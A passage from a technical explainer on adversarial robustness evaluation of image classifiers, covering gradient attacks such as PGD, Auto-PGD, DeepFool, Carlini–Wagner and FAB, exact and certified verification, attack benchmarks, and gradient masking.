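In exact arithmetic, this shrinkage would do no harm, because PGD uses only the sign of each derivative. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and above a margin of about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient then includes the direction that raises the rival's score but not the one that lowers the correct class's score. At much larger margins, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and the attack doesn't move. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) identifies these two effects, rounding and underflow,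 as key sources of error in attacks that use cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the network's scores by a positive constant made the same attack much more effective, although this rescaling changes none of the network's decisions and so cannot change its true robustness.

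The margin loss, −M, avoids this. Its gradient is ∇s_j − ∇s_y, where j is the highest-scoring wrong class, with a weight of 1 at any level of confidence. Multiplying the scores by an extreme constant could still cause numerical trouble, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which removes the scale by dividing −M by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. A correctly classified input has a DLR of −2/3 whether its scores are 30, 10 and 0 or 3, 1 and 0. The weight in the cross-entropy gradient differs between these two cases by a factor of more than 50 million.

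They compared the three losses on 43 networks designed to be robust, using the same attack each time. After the attack, average accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks and at most 5 points better on others. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss did about equally well on most of the networks they tested. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no single loss is reliable. In its tests, switching from cross-entropy to one of the other losses during a run always produced a stronger attack than using either loss throughout.

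### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein also designed Auto-PGD, a version of PGD in which the user chooses only the number of steps. The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box. The attack then checks its progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

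- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point it has found. The second rule detects cycles like the one in the two-dimensional example. Each update also includes part of the previous move, which steadies the path while the steps are large. A run can therefore explore the whole box early and finish with steps of around ε/64 near its best point.

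A longer run of Auto-PGD spends more time exploring, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps. Croce and Hein ran six fixed-step versions of PGD on each of the 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks on which a constant step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of these networks are of little help in finding adversarial examples, and that huge steps do better because they act as a partly informed random search.

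### Why local search works at all

The loss of a deep network is not concave in its input, so it can have many separate peaks, and a method that only climbs can stop at a low one. PGD succeeds anyway partly because any point with a negative margin is enough for an attack, even if the loss is higher elsewhere. In the earlier example of a picture with 3,072 equally sensitive values and a margin of 2, moving about 71% of the values in the right direction and the rest in the wrong one would reach the decision boundary, and there are an enormous number of ways to choose which values make up that 71%.

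Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and continued every run until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained to resist PGD. For any one image and network, the losses at the peaks PGD reached fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers.

The runs ended at different peaks. The distances between the final points were close to those between random points in the box, or about 1.4 in l2 distance for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. If the loss were linear across the box, every sufficiently long run would end in the same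 corner, so the linear approximation that justifies FGSM cannot hold over these distances.

Mądry and colleagues inferred from this that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find maxima with much higher loss, and that a network robust against PGD would therefore be robust against all such attacks.

### Testing the "universal" attack

If a hundred thousand random starts all give similar results, it is unlikely that more than about 3 in 100,000 starts would lead to a higher maximum. One could still exist, because in many dimensions even a large region can contain a tiny share of the starting points. Shrinking each side of a 3,072-dimensional box by 0.4%, for example, leaves less than a hundred-thousandth of its volume. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that they would be hard to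 find with gradient methods.

Gowal and colleagues showed that PGD can miss a better point even in a very simple case. Their input is a single number with three possible classes. Moving it to the right raises the score of one wrong class, but never enough to cause an error, while moving it all the way to the left gives the other wrong class the highest score. The margin loss uses whichever wrong class currently scores higher, so runs that start on the right climb to a peak where the input is still classified correctly. The attack succeeds half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two.

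MultiTargeted runs PGD separately for each wrong class t, with s_t − s_y as the loss. If the network is linear within the budget, each of these losses is linear too, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Trying every wrong class is then guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The margin loss lacks this guarantee because it is the maximum of several linear functions, so PGD can stop at a local maximum that is not global.

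One test of MultiTargeted used the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had published as a public challenge. The challenge's leaderboard listed the network's accuracy as 45.21% under an attack with 20 steps and ten restarts. A tuned PGD attack with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts lowered it to 44.51%. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted lowered it to 44.05%, and adding runs with the margin loss brought it to 44.03%. Ordinary PGD had stopped improving with more restarts, although it had not found all the adversarial examples.

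On the MNIST challenge network, ordinary PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues explain the difference by comparing gradients at many points around the same image. They found that the CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear near the data but the MNIST network was not, so on MNIST the number of restarts mattered more than the loss.

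Changing the search direction also helps. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) combine each new gradient with the previous search direction, in a proportion that depends on how the gradient has just changed. The search moves around more and switches between rival classes more often. With the margin loss, their method found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust networks. On about three-quarters of them, a single start did at least as well as five starts of Auto-PGD. The gains were small, though. On the 17 CIFAR-100 networks, the success rate with five starts was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points higher than Auto-PGD's on 16 and 0.2 points lower on the other.

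All these attacks use only gradients, so PGD is not the strongest gradient-only attack. The conjecture still roughly held on these networks, since better attacks changed the measured accuracy by about one percentage point. Counting the adversarial examples that these attacks still miss requires an exact solver.

### A convergence proof and its assumptions

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that PGD efficiently finds a local maximum of the squared error within a small l2 ball when the network has a single hidden layer and random, untrained weights. The hidden units are softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The proof also requires the network's output to stay away from the label everywhere in the ball, since the gradient of the squared error vanishes where the two are equal.

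With high probability, PGD with a small enough step size η comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum, in a number of steps of order 1/η². The argument follows the path of the attack:

1. Inside the ball the gradient never vanishes, so each step raises the loss by a fixed amount and the path soon reaches the surface.
2. On the surface, the attack can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Each such point is a true local maximum or minimum of the loss along the surface, never a saddle point, which would be a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others.
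3. A path from a random start never comes close to one of the minima, where progress would be very slow.
4. Near a maximum the loss curves downwards in every direction along the surface, and standard results guarantee that the path converges.

If the budget is smaller still, the surface has only one local maximum, which must be the global one, so PGD finds the worst perturbation. This fits the theorems about single steps, because random networks are nearly linear over short distances and a linear function has exactly one maximum on a sphere.

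The assumptions are far from practice. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is about 520 million units if the unknown constant is 1. More importantly, the proof covers only untrained networks. When Deng and colleagues started PGD at low points of the loss on an MNIST network, it escaped easily early in adversarial training but found escape much harder after many rounds. (A theorem in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) concerns something else. It shows that training the weights of very wide networks converges against whatever attack the trainer uses, not that the attack finds the worst perturbation.)

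### Can the path of an attack measure robustness?

A PGD run produces a whole series of losses and gradients, and most evaluations keep only the final result. In August 2026, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether the rest of the series indicates how robust a network is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and one small architecture trained in three ways: normally, against PGD with a budget of 0.1, and against PGD with a budget of 0.2. For each network, Durgule recorded 20-step attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images and tracked three things:

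- the loss at each step
- gradient alignment, meaning the cosine of the angle between the gradients at successive steps
- steps to failure, meaning the first step at which the network makes a mistake

The normally trained network usually failed at the first step. The loss curves of the other two networks were nearly the same, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies under attacks with a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves and gradient alignment describe the path of an attack but don't measure robustness, and that the number of steps to failure distinguishes the networks much better.

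The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so their loss curves should be similar. Steps to failure shouldn't differ much either, since these accuracies imply that roughly 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images stay correctly classified through all 20 steps. Gradient alignment did differ, although the paper's abstract describes it as similar. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 for the one trained with the larger budget. In this pair of networks, therefore, a steadier gradient direction was not a sign of greater robustness.

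*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) proposed comparing networks without attacking them, using a different kind of gradient alignment. Its score measures how well the edges in a picture coincide with the edges in a map of the signs of the picture's input gradient. The idea is that a robust network is most sensitive along the outlines of objects, while a fragile one has scattered sensitivities. Durgule's result concerns how the gradient changes during an attack, so it doesn't count against this method.

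Wang and colleagues tested the score on 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, using ten random unlabelled images at a time. Within groups of comparable models, it ordered 83.7% of pairs the same way as a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to 62.1% when they shuffled the positions of the gradient's values, so the spatial pattern provides much of the signal. Ranking 14 classifiers took about 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one of them.

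The score still ranked about one pair in six in the wrong order, and the result depends heavily on how the score is set up. The method chooses among 4,608 configurations, and choosing with knowledge of the right answer would have raised agreement to 97.8%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the score alongside attacks, to decide which models to attack first.

One vision-language model ranked first of seven under PGD but usually fifth by their alignment score, whichever pictures they used. They suggest that the score may capture an aspect of robustness that attacks miss. The score may also be inaccurate for that model, and nobody can check it by running the network, as they could with an adversarial example.

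## Searching for the smallest perturbation, and how close it comes to the true minimum

PGD tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so a single run gives a distance for each image, and these distances give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. If the attack finds adversarial examples for five images at l∞ distances of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255, 5/255 and 9/255, robust accuracy on those images is at most 60% for a budget of 2/255 and at most 20% for 8/255.

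### DeepFool: stepping to a flat boundary

If the margin were a linear function of the input, the decision boundary would be flat and its distance would have a simple formula. Write M for the margin at x and g for the margin's gradient. By the rule behind FGSM, a perturbation of size ε lowers a linear margin by at most ε‖g‖₂ in the l2 norm and ε‖g‖₁ in the l∞ norm. Setting this drop equal to M and solving for ε gives

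l2 distance = M/‖g‖₂, with δ = −M·g/‖g‖₂²

l∞ distance = M/‖g‖₁, with δ = −M·sign(g)/‖g‖₁

The CIFAR-10 picture from the earlier example has a margin of 2 and 3,072 derivatives, each 0.05 or −0.05. Its gradient has an l2 norm of 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.77 and an l1 norm of 0.05 × 3072 = 153.6. The boundary is therefore 2/2.77 ≈ 0.72 away in the l2 norm and 2/153.6 ≈ 0.013 (about 3.3/255) in the l∞ norm.

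The same perturbation achieves both distances here, because all the derivatives have the same size. If half of them had size 0.08 and the other half 0.02, the l∞ distance would still be 3.3/255, but the l2 distance would fall to 0.62. The best l2 perturbation would change the more sensitive values by 3.9/255 and the others by 1.0/255.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned these formulas into an attack on neural networks:

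1. For each wrong class, divide its gap to the correct class's score by the norm of that gap's gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary between the two classes.
2. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
3. If the label hasn't changed, recompute everything at the new point and step again.
4. At the end, multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often stop on the boundary without crossing it.

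The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. A class that trails the top score by 3 with a gradient of length 6 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 2.77 is about 0.72 away.

On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool found perturbations 4% to 23% smaller than those of the 2013 L-BFGS search and ran more than 30 times faster. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation's l2 norm was 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The GoogLeNet comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM isn't designed for the l2 norm and had to use one step size for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them.

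DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Suppose an input has two values, a and b are the changes to them, and the margin is 1 − a − b². At the original input the gradient points along a alone, so DeepFool moves to (1, 0), on the boundary, then overshoots to (1.02, 0). But the boundary curves towards the original input on either side. Its nearest points are at a = 0.5 and b = ±0.71, a distance of 0.87, so DeepFool overestimates the smallest distance by about 18%.

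### The Carlini–Wagner attack: trading size against margin

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced a slower and more thorough attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Like the L-BFGS search, it minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss, but it measures the loss by the margin:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(M(x + δ), 0)

The loss term is zero once the network makes a mistake, so from then on the attack only minimizes the perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library, gives a more general form that adds a constant κ to the margin, so the attack has to find an input on which the wrong class leads by at least κ.

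The constant c sets how much weight the sum gives to a positive margin. In the linear example, a perturbation of length r down the gradient lowers the margin to 2 − 2.77r, and the sum is smallest at r ≈ 1.39c as long as the margin stays positive. With c = 0.3, the attack stops at r = 0.42, where the margin is still 0.85 and the picture is correctly classified. With any c above about 0.52, the attack stops exactly at the boundary, at r = 0.72.

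A very large c can also be a problem in a real network, because the loss term then dominates the early steps and the attack may cross the boundary far from the point nearest the original input. The attack therefore uses binary search to choose c. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the attack uses the Adam optimiser and a change of variables that keeps every pixel valid, and is often much slower than other attacks.

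Much of the computation goes into repeating the whole optimisation for each value of c. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) avoids this by updating the perturbation and the constant together, as a two-player game. One update keeps the perturbation small, and the other raises the penalty while the image is still correctly classified. Another attack, DDN, has no penalty. It sets a trial limit on the perturbation's size, lowers the limit whenever the current perturbation succeeds and raises it whenever the perturbation fails.

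### FAB: staying close to the original image

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses DeepFool's main weakness, which is that nothing draws the search back towards the original image after the first step. Like DeepFool, the paper's attack, FAB, approximates the boundary as flat at each step. It then finds the point on this flat boundary nearest to the current input and the point nearest to the original image. The next input is a weighted average of these two points, pushed slightly further to help it cross the real boundary.

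If the network misclassifies the new input, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. The search therefore follows the boundary towards points closer to the original, whereas DeepFool stops at its first success. FAB also keeps pixels within their valid range when it computes the two nearest points, while DeepFool computes its steps without this limit and clips the result afterwards.

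The pull towards the original input solves the two-value example above. Suppose the search starts at (0.3, 0.3) and repeatedly moves to the point on the newest flat boundary that is closest to the original input. The distances are 0.935, 0.887, 0.869 and 0.866, the last of which is the true minimum to three decimals. FAB gives this closest point a weight of at most 0.1, so it approaches the minimum more gradually. The random start matters because a search from the original input would go to (1, 0), as DeepFool does, and the flat boundary there would keep returning it to that point.

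Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five l2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In l∞, PGD and FAB were much closer, at 46.1% and 45.5%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB in both norms.

FAB uses the ratio of a score gap to its gradient, so it avoids the scaling problem that can stop PGD with cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD left accuracy at 90.2%, and FAB reduced it to 0.3% without tuning.

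### Turning a network into an integer program

All these distances are upper bounds on the true minimum, and only an exact method can measure the gap. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built such a method by rewriting a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers.

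Everything in such a network is linear except the ReLUs. Consider a unit with input z and output y = max(z, 0), and suppose that z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for every input within the budget. Introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. If a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. So a indicates whether the unit is on. Further constraints keep the input within the budget and require a wrong class to outscore the correct one. The solutions of the program are then exactly the adversarial examples within the budget.

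A solver first lets each binary variable a take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. It then fixes these variables one at a time to 0 or 1 and discards any branch it can prove has no solution, until it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. To find the smallest l∞ perturbation, it minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the size of every pixel's change.

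The number of branches can double with each uncertain unit, but most units are fixed as either on or off. If z is negative for every input within the budget, the unit is always off, and if z is positive for every such input, it is always on, so neither case needs a variable a. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 could switch within a budget of 0.1, and for more than 95% of the images the solver didn't have to branch.

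This makes the size of a network a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, then a record for exact methods, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. Yet on an MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, about 300 of them uncertain, it ran out of time on 16%. Much of the difference comes from how the networks were trained. The large network was trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss, which tends to leave few units uncertain. This training also made the network much less accurate, and it misclassified 73% of ordinary test images.

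### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

For some networks, including the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the solver determined for every test image whether an adversarial example existed within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues found that, with a budget of 0.1, exactly 4.38% of the test images were either already misclassified by this network or had an adversarial example. PGD had found 4.11%. The researchers repeated the comparison on networks with the same architecture, each trained for a larger budget.

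| Budget | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. At the smallest budget, PGD missed about one vulnerable image in nine, which made its estimate of robust accuracy too high by only 0.27 percentage points.

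PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was well within the budget, and its success rate fell sharply as the true minimum distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the share of starting points that lead to an error. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, adversarial examples are likely to fill a good part of the permitted box, so many search paths reach them, but if it is barely inside the box, they may fill only a small corner. This suggests that training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just within the budget could make it look robust when it isn't.

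The measurement of success against distance used one random start per image, so restarts would probably find some of the adversarial examples it missed. Better losses and step sizes developed later should find more.

### How far the reported distances are from the minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the distances found by an attack were from the true minimum. They trained an MNIST network with 72 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, which was 97% accurate, and trained a second version on PGD examples. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then used an exact solver called Reluplex to find a closer adversarial example or prove that there was none. By repeatedly halving the range of possible distances, they located the minimum to within 0.001.

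For both networks, the exact minimum in the l∞ norm was on average about 12% smaller than the distance the attack found. In many cases the difference was 30% or 40%. The average supports using gradient attacks to measure robustness, but for a particular image the attack's distance can be well above the true minimum.

Local minima caused the large errors. Gradient descent converged to the true nearest example if the search began with a small step towards it, but small random steps hardly helped. A search that made a large error for one wrong label often did so for others. On the network trained against PGD, for instance, the exact examples for a picture of a 9 were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. Trying every wrong label is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

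These averages cover only the searches that Reluplex finished, 38 of 90 for the ordinary network. The finished searches had smaller distances than the unfinished ones, where the errors may be larger. On the other hand, Carlini and Wagner had developed their attack mainly for the l2 norm, and a method better suited to l∞ might have come closer to the true minimum.

An exact solver can also confirm that a defence works. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, training on PGD examples raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are true minimums, no future attack on these networks can find smaller perturbations for those images and target labels.

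### Why small networks may not represent large ones

The evidence doesn't show that attacks on large networks also come within about 12% of the minimum. A larger network can have many more units that switch within the budget, which divides the permitted region into more linear pieces and may create more local minima. A photograph also has many more values than an MNIST digit, so there are more directions to search. And the networks that exact solvers can handle are often unusual, because training that leaves few units uncertain also makes the network close to linear around each image.

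MNIST may exaggerate the problem in another way, since gradient attacks should do better on the CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues tested, which were more nearly linear. But PGD still missed at least 15% of the vulnerable images on a small CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255. The network misclassified 39.14% of images without an attack, and PGD raised this to 48.23%. Tjeng and colleagues' solver showed that the strongest possible attack would raise it to between 49.84% and 50.20%.

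### Certified lower bounds and the gap they leave

A cheaper way to prove robustness is to solve an easier problem whose answer is guaranteed to err on the safe side. The usual method keeps the constraints from the integer program but lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. Each uncertain ReLU can then output anything in a triangle:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If z ranges from −1 to 1, for example, a unit with an input of 0 may output anything up to 0.5, although the real ReLU outputs 0. The relaxed problem therefore allows every output the real network can produce, along with many it can't. If the lowest margin in the relaxed problem is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. If it is negative, the image might still be safe, because the real network may be unable to produce that margin. The largest budget for which the lowest margin is positive is a certified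 lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked whether better algorithms of this kind could close the gap between certificates and attacks. They proved that a large family of existing methods could do no better than the best relaxation of each layer taken separately. They then computed that best relaxation directly, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

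On MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on PGD examples, the smallest perturbation that PGD found was between 1.5 and 5 times the certified distance, within which no adversarial example exists. On CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 times as large. These figures come from ten images per dataset. The certified distances are loose lower bounds partly because the certification method considers each unit's range separately and ignores combinations of values that can't occur together. Loose ranges in one layer then make the ranges in the next layer looser.

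The true minimum lies in this gap. For ordinarily trained networks, when the exact minimum is known, it is usually closer to the distance found by the attack than to the certified distance. On two small networks of that kind, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified l∞ distance was less than half of the exact minimum. For networks trained to have good certificates, the certified value can be the closer one. On one MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the exact error was 59.85%. Salman and colleagues' relaxation gave an upper limit of 60.17%, which was closer than the lower limit of 57.29% from PGD.

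### Comparing attacks with one another

When the exact minimum cannot be computed and certificates are loose, an attack can still be compared with other attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. They gave each attack at most 2,000 queries per image, counting every forward or backward pass as one query. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that using varied networks keeps the ranking from favouring an attack that happens to suit one of them.

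They scored each attack by its robustness–perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. For comparison, they drew a best curve from the smallest distance any attack had found for each image. An attack's score, which they call optimality, is 100% if it matches the best distance on every image and 0% if it finds nothing within the range of the best curve.

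Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the best distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The area under the best curve is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 1, 3, 3 and 4 has an area of 2.75. An attack that found nothing up to a distance of 4 would have an area of 4. The first attack's score is therefore (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or about 83%.

In the l∞ norm, the best attack on CIFAR-10 was Auto-PGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn, which scored 97.6%. Auto-PGD works with a fixed perturbation budget, so Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. DDN led in the l2 norm with 92.9%. A version of DeepFool scored only 46.8% in l∞ and 40.6% in l2. Even FGSM, given the same search over budgets, scored higher in l∞, at 62.9%. FAB was not among the top five in any norm, despite its strong results in its inventors' tests. The benchmark's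 implementation of FAB needed two backward passes where one would have been enough, a disadvantage when queries are limited.

Programs that supposedly ran the same attack sometimes differed more in their results than different attacks did. On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% in l∞, while the original code scored 39.1%. By default, the library used the DLR loss and the original code used cross-entropy. Another library made five random starts by default, which used up its queries at large perturbation budgets before it reached smaller ones. A weak result may therefore reflect a default setting rather than the method. Nearly all the best attacks set the length of a step separately from the length of the gradient. The leading attacks also reduced their step size as they ran.

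### Attack frontiers and changing ranks

No attack scored 100%, so each one missed smaller perturbations that others found. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks to exploit this. Their "attack frontier" is the curve for the best distances found by a pool of attacks. Running every attack in full on each new network would take a lot of computation, so they looked for a selection that needs less but comes close to the frontier.

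Their algorithm begins with no attacks. At each step it gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average score most per extra query, and it stops when the total budget runs out. They used 17 robust networks to choose sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the sets on 13 others. The 12,000-query set reached average scores of 99.6% there in both l2 and l∞.

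This provides a check on AutoAttack, which tests one perturbation budget at a time. AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual l∞ budgets, by an average of 0.2 percentage points on the 13 new networks, but the new selection was stronger at the usual l2 budgets, by an average of 1.5 points. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, whose robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the new selection. AutoAttack's l∞ figures thus look close to what current gradient attacks can achieve, while its l2 figures can be several points too high.

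Scionis and colleagues also argue that defences should not be ranked at a single budget, because the curves of two networks can cross. At an l2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against l∞ attacks classified 70.3% of images correctly, and another trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together classified 58.9% correctly. At larger l2 budgets the order reversed, and the second network had slightly more area under its curve.

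Rerunning AutoAttack at ten different budgets moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks by at least two places in the l∞ ranking. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because at tiny budgets the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at huge ones nearly every network fails on nearly every image, so a few of the 1,000 test images can decide the order. Beyond the standard budget, only one pair of networks changed places in l∞. The case against ranking networks at a single budget is therefore stronger for l2 than for l∞.

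They also rank each defence by the area under its curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that matches, on each image, whichever network in the set is most robust there. This avoids choosing a budget, but it averages over all budgets, including ones that may not matter for a given use. The ranking still depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in l∞ was in the bottom half for every other norm.

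More queries can only lower a network's curve, so Scionis and colleagues save time by stopping some tests early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new defence without further tests. But the comparison holds only for the attacks they selected, since a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve further.

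The frontier has the same limitation, because it shows only the best that a particular pool of attacks has achieved. If all the attacks get stuck in similar local minima, they will all score well even though much closer adversarial examples exist. Every attack in this pool follows gradients, so a defence that makes gradients misleading could defeat them all.

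## When gradients mislead the attack

A gradient attack can fail because the network has no adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size, or because the network's gradients don't lead the attack to the ones that exist, which is called gradient masking. The measured robust accuracy looks equally good in both cases, and researchers have often mistaken gradient masking for robustness.

### A staircase with a boundary nearby

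Take a network whose input is a single number. Let t be the change to that number, with a budget of 0.1 in either direction, and suppose that the margin is

M(t) = 0.5 − 10t

The derivative is −10, so PGD raises t and crosses the decision boundary at t = 0.05.

A second network replaces the slope with a staircase. Its margin is constant on each stretch of length 0.01 and equals the original network's margin at the midpoint of that stretch. As t rises from zero, the margin is 0.45, then 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and just past t = 0.05 it is −0.05. The two networks make the same mistakes, but the derivative of the staircase is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. PGD started at t = 0 computes a gradient of zero and never moves. A random start would land beyond the boundary a quarter of the time, but random starts don't help with an image of thousands of pixels, where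 random changes hardly move the margin.

A robust network might have a margin of 0.5 − 2t. Its margin is still 0.3 at the edge of the budget, so no attack within it can succeed. PGD from t = 0 fails on both this network and the staircase.

An attacker can get past the staircase by measuring how the margin changes over a finite step. The margin falls from 0.45 at t = 0 to 0.25 at t = 0.02, and dividing the change by the distance recovers the slope of −10. The attacker could also delete the rounding and attack the smooth version. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence with a flaw of this kind. The defence passed its output y through log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing the function broke the defence.

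### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. The defender trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant called the temperature, for example 100, before converting them to probabilities. The defender removes this division after training. On an MNIST network, the defense cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to 0.5%.

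The missing division explains much of the effect. The network learned to produce scores that are large enough even after division by 100, so without the division its margins are about 100 times their usual size. A margin of 2 becomes 200, which is large enough for the whole gradient of the cross-entropy loss to round to zero, but the decision boundary does not move.

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner introduced an attack that avoids this problem by lowering the margin directly. They showed that it succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation.

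### Three kinds of unusable gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference that were claimed, but not proven, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on designs that made their gradients unusable. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the level claimed.

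Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is discontinuous or numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, was meant to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

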